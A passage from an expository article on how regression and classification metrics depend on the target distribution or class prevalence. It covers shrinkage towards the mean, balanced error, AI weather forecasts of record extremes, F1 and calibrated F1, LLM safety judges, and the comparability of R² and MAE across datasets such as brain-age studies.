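| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
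| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

This happens because an extreme value usually occurs when the predictable and unpredictable parts have the same sign. With $s = 0.2$, cases with a true value of 3 have an average predictable part of 2.4 and an average unpredictable part of 0.6. Even the ideal predictor cannot anticipate the 0.6. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with $s = 2/3$. The ideal forecast had an MSE of 0.67 over all cases, but 2.12 over those with true values above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%. A larger error at rare values therefore does not by itself show that a model is faulty.

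In a bell curve the extreme values are also the rare ones, but shrinkage does not depend on their being rare. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a neural network on 1,000 cases spread evenly over the target range. The target was exactly twice the true input, but the network received the input with random measurement error added. When the measurement error had the same standard deviation as the true inputs, the predictions rose by only about 0.5 for each unit of increase in the true value. When it was a third as large, they rose by about 0.9. A simple linear regression gave the same results, and they match the formula

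$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma_x/\sigma_{\text{range}})^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is this slope, $\sigma_x$ the standard deviation of the measurement error and $\sigma_{\text{range}}$ that of the true inputs. In the Gaussian example, the slope is $1-s$. The number of training cases does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them would not help.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a bias. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes a neural network that underestimated the largest values and overestimated the smallest. It says that "this is not a bias", because among cases with the same prediction the errors average out to zero. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, do call it a bias, because the errors do not average out among cases with the same true value.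 For linear regression they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}-Y\mid Y=y] = (R^2-1)(y-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean target value. This holds exactly if the average inputs change along a straight line as the target value rises, as they do for Gaussian data.

How much this bias matters depends on what people do with the predictions. Lee and Chen give the example of research that estimates people's ages from brain scans and interprets the difference from their real age as a sign of fast or slow ageing. If the average age is 50 and $R^2$ is 0.6, the model will estimate healthy 80-year-olds to be 68 on average, which makes their brains look young for their age. Shrinkage can also make an effect look smaller, as *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) warns for studies that use poverty estimates from satellite images to evaluate aid.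 The estimates for places with and without aid both shrink towards the overall average, so the difference between them shrinks too. Lee and Chen propose fitting the regression under the constraint that predictions rise one for one with true values, which removes the shrinkage but cannot give a lower squared error on the training data than ordinary regression.

Sorting cases by prediction instead of true value helps distinguish shrinkage from some kinds of fault. When the ideal predictor outputs 2.4, the true values average 2.4. If the true values average 3 when a model predicts 2.4, the model is underpredicting in a way that its developers could correct. A poor model can also pass this check, for example by always predicting the overall mean, so finding out how much of the error was avoidable requires a better model with the same inputs.

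Kowatsch and colleagues' second example is harder to interpret for this reason. They trained a network to predict the number of rings in the shells of abalone, a kind of sea snail, using a well-known dataset in which values around 10 are common and values above 15 are rare. The error was low at 10 rings and rose almost linearly above that, and they concluded that the network had learned to predict only common values. But under the Gaussian assumptions above, the ideal predictor's average error also rises linearly. It rises by about $s$ for each additional ring in the shell, whereas the error of a constant prediction rises by one ring.

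### The hidden error in nine sensor tasks

To see how much an average can hide, Puetz and colleagues compared the ordinary MAE with a balanced MAE, which gives equal-width parts of the target range equal weight. They trained a neural network ten times on each of their nine tasks. The table gives the average results, in each task's own unit, together with the imbalance ratio, which compares the density of training cases in the middle half of the distribution with that in the tails:

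| Task | Imbalance ratio | MAE | Balanced MAE | Balanced MAE ÷ MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PM2.5 (fine particles) | 15.6 | 38.4 | 185.3 | 4.83 |
| PM10 (particles) | 12.9 | 54.7 | 242.1 | 4.43 |
| Monterey (sideways velocity) | 41.2 | 0.129 | 0.438 | 3.40 |
| Targa '13 (sideways velocity) | 26.0 | 0.051 | 0.095 | 1.88 |
| Chemical concentration | 12.1 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 1.67 |
| Heart rate | 8.0 | 4.13 | 5.16 | 1.25 |
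| Tyre temperature | 8.9 | 3.11 | 3.43 | 1.10 |
| Targa '14 (sideways velocity) | 16.8 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 1.07 |
| Battery charge | 2.0 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 1.06 |

The balanced error is more than three times the ordinary error on three of the tasks, and differs from it by 10% or less on three others. The PM10 model's overall MAE of 54.7 does not show how badly it did at concentrations above 600, which are high enough to lead to public health warnings. In that range, it did about as badly as a model that always predicts the median.

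The imbalance ratio only roughly predicts the size of the hidden error, with a rank correlation of about 0.53 over the nine tasks. Targa '14 is more imbalanced than either air-quality task, yet its ordinary and balanced errors are nearly the same. A dataset's target distribution shows how little weight the tails have in the average, but not how much worse the model does on them.

The balanced MAE doesn't show how much of the error a better model could avoid either. The highest noise ratio that Puetz and colleagues report is for PM10, at the same high concentrations where the errors are large. Always predicting the median would give a balanced MAE of about 352 on this task, and the network's 242 is just under a third lower. Without better inputs or a better model for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

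### Record-breaking weather

Weather researchers have publicly disagreed about this question. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a high-resolution, physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The paper divides the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, it finds the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. It tests the forecasts on the years 2018 and 2020. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counted separately for each cell and time.

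Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE for temperature than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models did better on wind. On record-breaking values alone, HRES had the lower RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest for short-term forecasts. With two forecasts a day for each cell, only about one case in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model's mean squared error on heat records rose by 10 square degrees, its overall MSE would rise by less than 0.01, so the difference could not have been seen in the average.

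The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. The underestimate grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models cannot extrapolate and that their predictions are implicitly capped near the most extreme weather in the training data. They argue that HRES has no such limit because the laws of physics also apply to unprecedented weather.

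Two replies in October 2026 gave shrinkage as an alternative explanation. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of that average would underestimate events selected for being extreme, and the underestimate would be larger for more extreme events. HRES instead calculates a single possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as the weather itself. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the physics-based system has the same weakness when it predicts an average. The European centre also runs an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that represent different ways the weather could develop. On heat records, HRES predicted higher temperatures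 than the ensemble average more than 80% of the time and had a much lower RMSE.

Wessel and colleagues then compared the physics-based ensemble with ensembles from two AI models. On heat records in 2022, the averages of the AI ensembles had an RMSE of 1.4 to 2.9 °C, depending on the length of the forecast, against 2.8 to 4.1 °C for the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble did about as well on both measures, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and found them better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length, though their advantage on wind shrank for larger records and longer forecasts.

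Selecting cases by outcome can favour a model that predicts too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES was still better. In another test, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down by various amounts, which can offset a steady underestimate. For the same share of records detected, a larger share of HRES's record forecasts came true. These results are harder to explain by shrinkage alone, but in most of the comparisons they judged the AI models and HRES against different reconstructions of the actual weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only this reference data could reverse the ranking of the models.

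The success of the AI ensembles is strong evidence that at least some AI models can forecast weather more extreme than their training data. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi may still extrapolate poorly, in addition to shrinking their forecasts towards the mean. Either problem would make the underestimate grow with the size of the record, so that pattern cannot show whether these models have both.

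## The same problem in accuracy and the F-measure

Classification models assign each case to a category instead of predicting a number. Their average scores also depend on how common each category is in the test data, and researchers have written much more about this version of the problem. With only two categories, we can calculate the size of the effect with simple arithmetic.

### The confusion matrix

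Suppose a spam filter sorts incoming email. Spam is the *positive* class and ordinary email is the *negative* class. In an example from Straube and Krell (2014), in *How to evaluate an agent's behavior to infrequent events?*, a classifier recognises 90% of positives and 70% of negatives. If the filter performs like this on 100 spam emails and 400 ordinary ones, the results are:

| | Marked as spam | Let through |
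| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Ordinary email | 120 false positives (FP) | 280 true negatives (TN) |

This table is a **confusion matrix**. The *prevalence*, $\pi$, is the share of cases that belong to the positive class, here 0.2. The common metrics all combine the same four counts:

| Metric | Formula | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 |
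| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.30 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.74 |
| F-measure (F1) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.80 |

Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches, and precision is the share of marked emails that really are spam. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two.

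### One filter, three class ratios

A filter that let every email through would have an accuracy of 0.80 on these 500 emails, better than the 0.74 of the filter that catches 90% of the spam. Accuracy is an average of the two class rates, weighted by how common the classes are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{TNR} = 0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8\times 0.7 = 0.74$$

This has the same form as the split of the MSE by target range, but with two classes instead of intervals. A filter that does nothing scores 1 on the class that makes up 80% of the emails and 0 on the other.

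F1 gives no credit for true negatives, so the filter that does nothing gets an F1 of 0. But F1 depends on prevalence too. To see how, divide its numerator and denominator by the number of positive cases, TP + FN. The true positives become TPR and the false negatives become 1 − TPR. There are $(1-\pi)/\pi$ negative cases for each positive one, so the false positives become $\text{FPR}\,(1-\pi)/\pi$:

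$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{1+\text{TPR}+\text{FPR}\,\dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}}$$

With equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails, this is $1.8/(1.9+0.3)\approx 0.82$. With four ordinary emails for each spam email, it is $1.8/(1.9+1.2)\approx 0.58$. The filter treats each kind of email exactly as before, and only the mix has changed:

| Spam : ordinary | False positives per 100 spam emails | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
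| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 : 4 | 120 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 1 : 99 | 2,970 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions when prevalence changes. Baygin and colleagues calculate both for a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9. As prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.001, accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900, because the classifier is better at recognising negatives, while F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016.

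The F1 that a useless classifier can reach also changes with prevalence. Marking every email as spam gives an F1 of 0.67 when the ratio of spam to legitimate email is 1:1, and 0.33 when it is 1:4. An F1 of 0.58 is therefore worse than marking everything as spam in the first dataset and much better in the second.

### Averages of class rates

Balanced accuracy stays at 0.80 in the table because it depends only on TPR and TNR. Straube and Krell recommend metrics of this kind for comparing experiments with different class ratios. Others are the G-mean, which is the square root of TPR × TNR, and the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between true and predicted classes coded as 0 and 1, does change with the class ratio.

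Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, extends the analysis to any number of classes. He calls a metric *prevalence invariant* if multiplying the number of cases in any class leaves it unchanged, as long as the proportions of right and wrong answers within the class stay the same. Macro recall, the unweighted mean of the recall for each class, meets this definition. It equals the accuracy a classifier would have if all classes were the same size, and with two classes it is the same as balanced accuracy.

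A metric labelled "macro" can still depend on class sizes. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, and each of these depends on precision, which changes with the sizes of the other classes. Some researchers use the same name for the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, and the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. In Opitz's sample of 42 reports on language-processing competitions, only 10 gave a formula for their metric. One team reported that it had developed its system with the wrong version of macro F1 in mind.

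An unweighted average can still be relatively high when recall on one class is low. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral, which the organisers scored by macro recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes, an average of 68.1%. The fifth-placed system averaged 66.9%, but its recalls were all between 64.0% and 69.8%, and its accuracy was higher than the winner's. It may be the better choice for someone who needs reliable results on every class.

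Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a practical reason for using class rates. Developers often use one language model as a "judge" of whether another model's responses break safety rules, and then compare models by the share of responses that the judge flags. If the true share of violations is $x$, the judge flags a share

$$y = \text{TPR}\,x + \text{FPR}\,(1-x)$$

When the true shares of two models differ by $\Delta x$, the shares that a judge flags differ by $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\Delta x$. The factor TPR − FPR equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the largest part of the true difference.

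Their example compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 | **0.81** |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.08 | **0.90** | **0.47** | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues conclude that choosing by accuracy or F1 gives the wrong judge, but the two judges in their example are nearly tied. Judge A flags more responses, so the share it flags varies more from one sample to the next, which makes a given difference harder to detect. Dividing TPR − FPR by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B, so they would detect a small difference between models about equally well. If only 2% of responses were violations, judge B would do slightly better. Still, in a simulation of 100,000 scenarios with prevalences between 1% and 50%,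 choosing by balanced accuracy gave the best of three judges 75% of the time, against 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

### Choosing a classifier by its F1

Most classifiers produce a score, and their developers choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. If they choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, prevalence affects which cases the classifier labels positive as well as its reported quality.

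Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, work out what happens as positives become rarer. In one of their examples, the two classes follow bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart. The best classifier marks a case as positive when its measurements are more than $\delta$ times as probable in the positive class as in the negative class. The threshold $\delta$ that maximises F1 rises without limit as prevalence approaches zero:

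| Prevalence | Threshold $\delta$ with the highest F1 | TPR | TNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 4.85 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 10.1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 18.8 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At a prevalence of 0.01%, the classifier with the highest F1 finds only about 1% of the positives. Accuracy is worse. The threshold that maximizes it is $(1-\pi)/\pi$, so at a prevalence of 10% the threshold is already 9 and the classifier finds fewer than 5% of the positives.

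Balanced accuracy has the opposite problem. Its best threshold is always 1, so at every prevalence the classifier finds 69% of the positives and wrongly marks 31% of the negatives as positive. At a prevalence of 0.01%, that is about 4,500 false alarms for each positive it finds. Holzmann and Klar consider a threshold that ignores prevalence undesirable in most cases.

As a compromise, they propose adding a constant to the denominator of F1 and similar metrics so that the best threshold can't rise above a fixed limit. They tested this on simulated data in which the classes were easier to separate. At a prevalence of 1%, the classifier that maximised one such robust F-score found 76% of the positives, while the one that maximised an ordinary F-measure favouring recall over precision found 43%. But the robust version produced about 12 false alarms per detection, compared with about 3 for the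 ordinary one. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and that can't be determined from any metric.

### When precision should depend on prevalence

The fall in precision from 0.75 to 0.03 is a real change for someone who looks through a spam folder. When only 1% of incoming email is spam, 97% of the emails in the folder are ordinary. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.80 and doesn't reflect this change. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) accordingly say in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* that dependence on prevalence is not a fault in itself, since prevalence is part of what makes a dataset difficult.

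Precision should then refer to the prevalence that the user will meet, which may not be that of the test set. Dividing TP and FP by the total number of cases gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

so anyone who knows the class rates can calculate the precision at another prevalence. Precision alone is not enough to do this, which is one reason Opitz recommends reporting the recall for each class.

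Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the error that results when researchers assume a detector's precision in one setting will hold in another. Their detector uses sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures to find the times of economic announcements, and official calendars show which detections are real. Its precision was 1.00 on the scheduled dates of interest-rate announcements, all of which are real events. It was 0.91 on the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which brought a jobs report, and 0.18 on a broad set of business days, about 10% of which brought an inflation report. A researcher who had averaged the results from the first two sets would have expected 0.955 on the third.

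The formula predicts 0.177 for the business days, close to the measured 0.183. But Huang and colleagues used the detector's actual TPR on those days, which a forecaster would not know. It was about 0.66 by their counts, compared with 0.90 on the interest-rate dates. Using 0.90 instead predicts a precision of 0.23, which is less accurate but still far closer to the measured value than 0.955. Class rates carry over exactly only under target shift, when the positive cases in the new setting are of the same kind as those in the old one.

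### Fixing a reference prevalence

Siblini and colleagues offer a way to keep precision and F1 while making them comparable between datasets. They calculate what each metric would be at a reference prevalence, $\pi_0$, by changing the weight of the false positives:

$$\text{calibrated precision} = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+w\,\text{FP}}, \qquad w=\frac{\pi\,(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Calibrated F1 combines this precision with ordinary recall. For the spam filter at a ratio of 1:4, a reference prevalence of 0.5 gives $w=0.25$, so the 120 false positives count as 30. Precision returns to 0.75 and F1 to 0.82, the same as at 1:1.

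Calibrated F1 can be used to monitor a fraud detector over time. If the detector's ordinary F1 falls in a month with little fraud, the cause may be the lower prevalence or new kinds of fraud that it misses. Calibrated F1 removes the effect of prevalence, so if it also falls by more than chance would explain, the classes themselves have probably changed.

The choice of $\pi_0$ can change which model looks better. Judge B has the higher F1 at the actual prevalence of 8.3%, but with $\pi_0=0.5$ judge A has the higher calibrated F1, 0.80 compared with 0.69. Siblini and colleagues also found that, in four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, calibrated metrics with $\pi_0=0.5$ ranked models more like the area under the ROC curve than like the original metrics. They recommend setting $\pi_0$ to a realistic value, such as the historical average, or to the lowest prevalence expected in use for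 a cautious estimate.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used calibrated F1 to identify what the features of a sparse autoencoder represent. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen compared the posts on which each feature was active with the topic tags that users had given those posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Some tags are much more common than others, so ordinary F1 scores would not have been comparable between tags.

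A reference prevalence of 0.5 worked poorly, and after tuning they settled on 0.001, which penalises false positives heavily. They suggest that this helps because users often leave out tags for minor topics. With a heavy penalty, it is better to count a feature only when it is active through much of a post, as it would be for the post's main topic. They also ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts. Calibration removes the systematic effect of rarity, but a score based on a handful of positive cases still varies a lot by chance.

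### From two classes to a range of values

Baygin and colleagues list which metrics change with prevalence, and they mark MAE, RMSE and R² as "not applicable". Regression has no positive class, so it has no prevalence, but the target distribution plays the same role. If the two classes are coded as target values of 0 and 1, accuracy is 1 minus the MSE, because each wrong answer has a squared error of 1 and each right answer an error of 0. The spam filter's conditional error is 0.1 at a target value of 1 and 0.3 at 0. At a ratio of 1:4, its MSE is $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.3=0.26$. Giving the two target values equal weight makes the error 0.2, which is 1 minus its balanced accuracy.

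The other concepts correspond as follows:

| Classification | Regression |
| --- | --- |
| Prevalence | Target distribution |
| True positive and true negative rates | Conditional errors |
| Accuracy | MSE or MAE |
| Balanced accuracy | Balanced error |
| Reference prevalence | A target distribution chosen in advance |
| Precision | Average true value among cases with the same prediction |

Krell and Wehbe drew this analogy in 2020, after Krell's 2014 paper with Straube. They write that the most direct counterpart of balanced accuracy gives each bin of the target range the same weight. Other researchers have adapted precision and recall to regression, which requires someone to specify the target values that matter.

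A classification problem already has classes, but in regression someone has to choose the bins, and the choice affects the score. With two bins, divided at 1.2 m/s², the five-case acceleration table has a balanced MAE of 0.525, the mean of its conditional errors of 0.05 and 1.0. With bins 0.1 m/s² wide, each case has its own bin, so if empty bins are left out, the balanced MAE is 0.24, the same as the ordinary MAE.

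The average error within a bin is also less stable than a class rate. Under target shift, a spam filter catches the same share of spam however much there is, but the average error in a bin from 2.0 to 2.5 m/s² can change, because the new dataset may have more cases near 2.5 and the model may be worse there. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer cases, so their averages are noisier. Krell and Wehbe call a regression metric distribution invariant if a fixed model gets the same value on any two datasets that cover the range of interest and share the same underlying relationship. Opitz's definition is easier to satisfy because it holds the proportions of errors within each class constant.

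A classifier that fails completely on one of ten classes loses at most 0.1 of its balanced accuracy, but a single bin can add any amount to the balanced MAE because regression errors have no fixed upper limit. For example, if one of ten equally weighted bins holds a single case with an error of 100, that case adds 10 to the balanced MAE, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

For the same reason, a balanced error has no universal reference point. In a two-class problem, any classifier that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but the balanced MAE of a constant prediction depends on the range of the target values. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 10, always predicting the midpoint gives a balanced MAE of 2.5, while on a range from 0 to 20 it gives 5.

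## Why scores from different datasets are not comparable

The same model can get very different scores on two test sets, because its average error depends on how often each target value occurs. Model A, the temperature model that is off by 1 °C on ordinary days and 5 °C on hot ones, has an MSE of 1.24 when 1% of the test days are hot and 5.80 when 20% are. If someone made each of its errors 10% smaller and published the MSE from the second test set, the improved model's score would be 4.70. That is nearly four times the original model's score on the first test set, so a reader comparing the two published scores would pick the worse model.

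### R² and correlation

R² has no unit, so it may seem better suited to comparing datasets. Dividing both sums in its formula by the number of cases gives

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $\text{Var}(Y)$ is the variance of the target values in the test set. An RMSE of 1 °C therefore gives an R² of $1-1/1.5^2\approx 0.56$ in a town where temperatures have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and $1-1/3^2\approx 0.89$ in a town where it is 3 °C. The forecasts are equally accurate, but the trivial rival that always predicts the average is harder to beat where the temperature varies less. In the second town, a forecast with an RMSE of 2 °C would also have an R² of 0.56, despite errors twice as large.

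Correlation changes in the same way. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true temperature, the correlation is $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the temperature and 1 is the variance of the errors. This gives 0.83 in the first town and 0.95 in the second.

R² can also stay almost the same while the error changes a lot. Suppose ordinary days average 20 °C and hot days 36 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C within each group. As the share of hot days rises from 1% to 20%, the temperature variance rises from 11.5 to 50. Model A's MSE more than quadruples, but its R² only falls from 0.89 to 0.88.

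### Combining datasets

Pooling two datasets can raise R² without any change in the predictions. Suppose two datasets of equal size each have a target standard deviation of 1 and an RMSE of 0.8, which gives an R² of 0.36 in both. If their mean target values are 0 and 4, each mean is 2 away from the pooled mean, and the pooled variance is $1+2^2=5$. The MSE is still 0.64, so the pooled R² is $1-0.64/5\approx 0.87$. Predicting the dataset mean for every case would give an R² of 0 on each dataset but 0.80 on the pooled data, so most of the 0.87 comes from the difference between the two means.

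Hydrologists score simulations of river flow with the same formula, which they call Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a simulation has an NSE of 0.77 over one period, 0.75 during a large event that follows, and 0.80 over the two combined.

The overall value can never be lower than the lowest value for a part. To see why, let $S_k$ be the sum of squared distances between the target values in part $k$ and that part's own mean. The model's squared errors in the part add up to $(1-R^2_k)S_k$. If $R^2_{\min}$ is the lowest R² of any part, then

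$$R^2_{\text{all}} = 1-\frac{\sum_k (1-R^2_k)S_k}{S_{\text{all}}} \;\ge\; 1-(1-R^2_{\min})\frac{\sum_k S_k}{S_{\text{all}}} \;\ge\; R^2_{\min}$$

The last step holds because $\sum_k S_k$, the total squared distance of the target values from their own part's mean, is at most $S_{\text{all}}$, their total squared distance from the common mean. The only upper limit is that R² can't exceed 1.

Klotz and colleagues also examined a neural network's simulation of a river in a dry region. Its NSE was above 0.7 over the whole period but below 0 in four individual years, and below −0.5 in two of those. They then divided every year's MSE by the same variance, taken from the training period. The yearly scores varied less, and the overall score fell within their range, so they concluded that the changing denominator largely explained the apparently terrible years. With a fixed denominator, however, R²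 is just the MSE on another scale, so it still depends on how frequent each target value is. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that its only practical advantage over the MSE is a more familiar range of values.

*Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) shows that averaging R², known in hydrology as Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), over many datasets instead of pooling them amounts to dividing each dataset's squared errors by the variance of its target values. Errors therefore count for more in datasets whose targets vary little, such as flow records from steady rivers. Suppose flow has a variance of 1 in one river and 100 in another. A model with MSEs of 0.2 and 30 has an average NSE of 0.75, while a model with MSEs of 0.6 and 20 has an average NSE of only 0.60, even though its average MSE is lower (10.3 against 15.1).

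This weighting changes which forecast is best. Suppose the flow over two days will be either 0 and then 1, or 0 and then 10, with equal probability. For the second day, a forecast of 5.5, the expected flow, has the lowest expected squared error. But the forecast with the highest expected NSE is about 1.1, because the flows of 0 and 1 have a hundredth of the variance, so errors in that case get a hundred times the weight. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that the difference between the two best forecasts disappears in long series under certain conditions.

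### Estimating age from brain scans

Research on estimating people's ages from brain scans offers a test of these effects on real data. De Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, trained models on measurements of brain volume, surface area and thickness from two collections of scans. UK Biobank is large but has few ages, while Cam-CAN, a study in Cambridge, is small but covers almost all of adult life. They trained a separate model for each collection and always tested it on people whom it had not been trained on:

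| | UK Biobank | Cam-CAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 37,156 | 622 |
| Age range (years) | 45–82 | 18–87 |
| Standard deviation of age (years) | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| MAE (years) | **4.14** | 7.40 |
| RMSE (years) | **5.17** | 9.13 |
| Correlation | 0.73 | **0.87** |
| R² | 0.53 | **0.75** |

The UK Biobank model has lower MAE and RMSE, but the Cam-CAN model has a higher correlation and R². De Lange and colleagues conclude that the errors are smaller in UK Biobank because its age range is narrower, not because the model is better. They also varied the age range within UK Biobank, since the two datasets differ in size and scanners too.

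In one experiment, models were trained and tested on people from the same age range, with equal numbers of people each time. RMSE, MAE, correlation and R² all fell as the range narrowed from 45–82 to 65–82 years, so the models appeared to improve on the first two metrics and get worse on the other two. A model that always predicts the average age has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the ages, which is 3.7 years among people aged 65 to 82. Even without using any information from the scans, it would have a smaller error in that group than the trained model has over the full range.

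De Lange and colleagues also trained one model on the full range and applied it to test sets with different age ranges. They report the mean and standard deviation of the errors, from which the RMSE and R² follow:

| Ages in test set | Mean age | Mean error (years) | RMSE (years) | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45–82 | 64.2 | −0.1 | 5.28 | 0.50 |
| 50–82 | 64.5 | −0.3 | 5.15 | 0.50 |
| 55–82 | 66.2 | −2.0 | 5.14 | 0.30 |
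| 60–82 | 68.2 | −4.0 | 6.00 | −0.50 |
| 65–82 | 70.6 | −6.4 | 7.75 | −3.43 |

Here RMSE falls slightly and then rises, while R² drops sharply. Shrinkage towards the mean explains part of this, because the model underestimates older people's ages and the narrower test sets contain only older people.

But the underestimates are suspiciously large. The average prediction is about 64.2 years in all five test sets, even though the average age rises by more than six years. An unchanged model with an R² of 0.50 over the full range should give older groups higher predictions. One possible explanation is that de Lange and colleagues subtracted the median from each brain measurement when preparing the data. If they did this separately for each test set, they would have removed most of the difference between older and younger groups. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, an ideal predictor that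 explains half the variance over the full range would have an RMSE between 4.9 and 5.3 years in all five test sets, while its R² would fall from 0.50 to about −1.1. The large fall in R² is therefore believable, but most of the rise in RMSE may come from the data preparation.

Many brain-age studies also adjust their predictions for shrinkage, which makes published scores still harder to compare. A common method fits a straight line to the predictions, with slope $\alpha$ and intercept $\beta$, and then computes

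$$\text{corrected prediction} = \text{prediction} + \text{true age} - (\alpha\times\text{true age}+\beta)$$

This formula includes the true age the model is supposed to estimate. If a useless model predicts 64 for everyone, the line has a slope of 0 and an intercept of 64, so every corrected prediction equals the true age exactly. In UK Biobank, the correction lowered the MAE from 4.14 to 2.97 years and raised R² from 0.53 to 0.76. When de Lange and colleagues shuffled some people's ages to degrade the data, the correction improved the least accurate models the most.

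The effect of the age range is especially clear in studies of children. Whitmore and Beck (2025), in *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction*, note that MAEs are typically 0.5 to 1.5 years in young people, whereas 3 to 6 years counts as good in adults. They compare an MAE of 0.35 years for ages 9 to 14 with one of 3.5 years for ages 40 to 87, both of which are about 7% of the age range. They advise researchers to report the age range alongside the MAE, and to add a normalised figure if they want to compare results. They consider how to compare the errors of youth and adult models an open question.

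Dividing the MAE by the age range does not make scores from different datasets comparable. The MAE is about 11% of the range in both UK Biobank and Cam-CAN, so the two models look equally good. Divided by the standard deviation of age, it is 0.55 in UK Biobank and 0.40 in Cam-CAN, so the Cam-CAN model looks clearly better. The range depends only on the youngest and oldest participants, so one additional volunteer can change it.

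### Distribution invariance

Krell and Wehbe define a distribution-invariant metric as one that gives a fixed model the same value on any two datasets that cover the range of interest and share the same underlying relationship. Such a metric would make scores from different datasets comparable.

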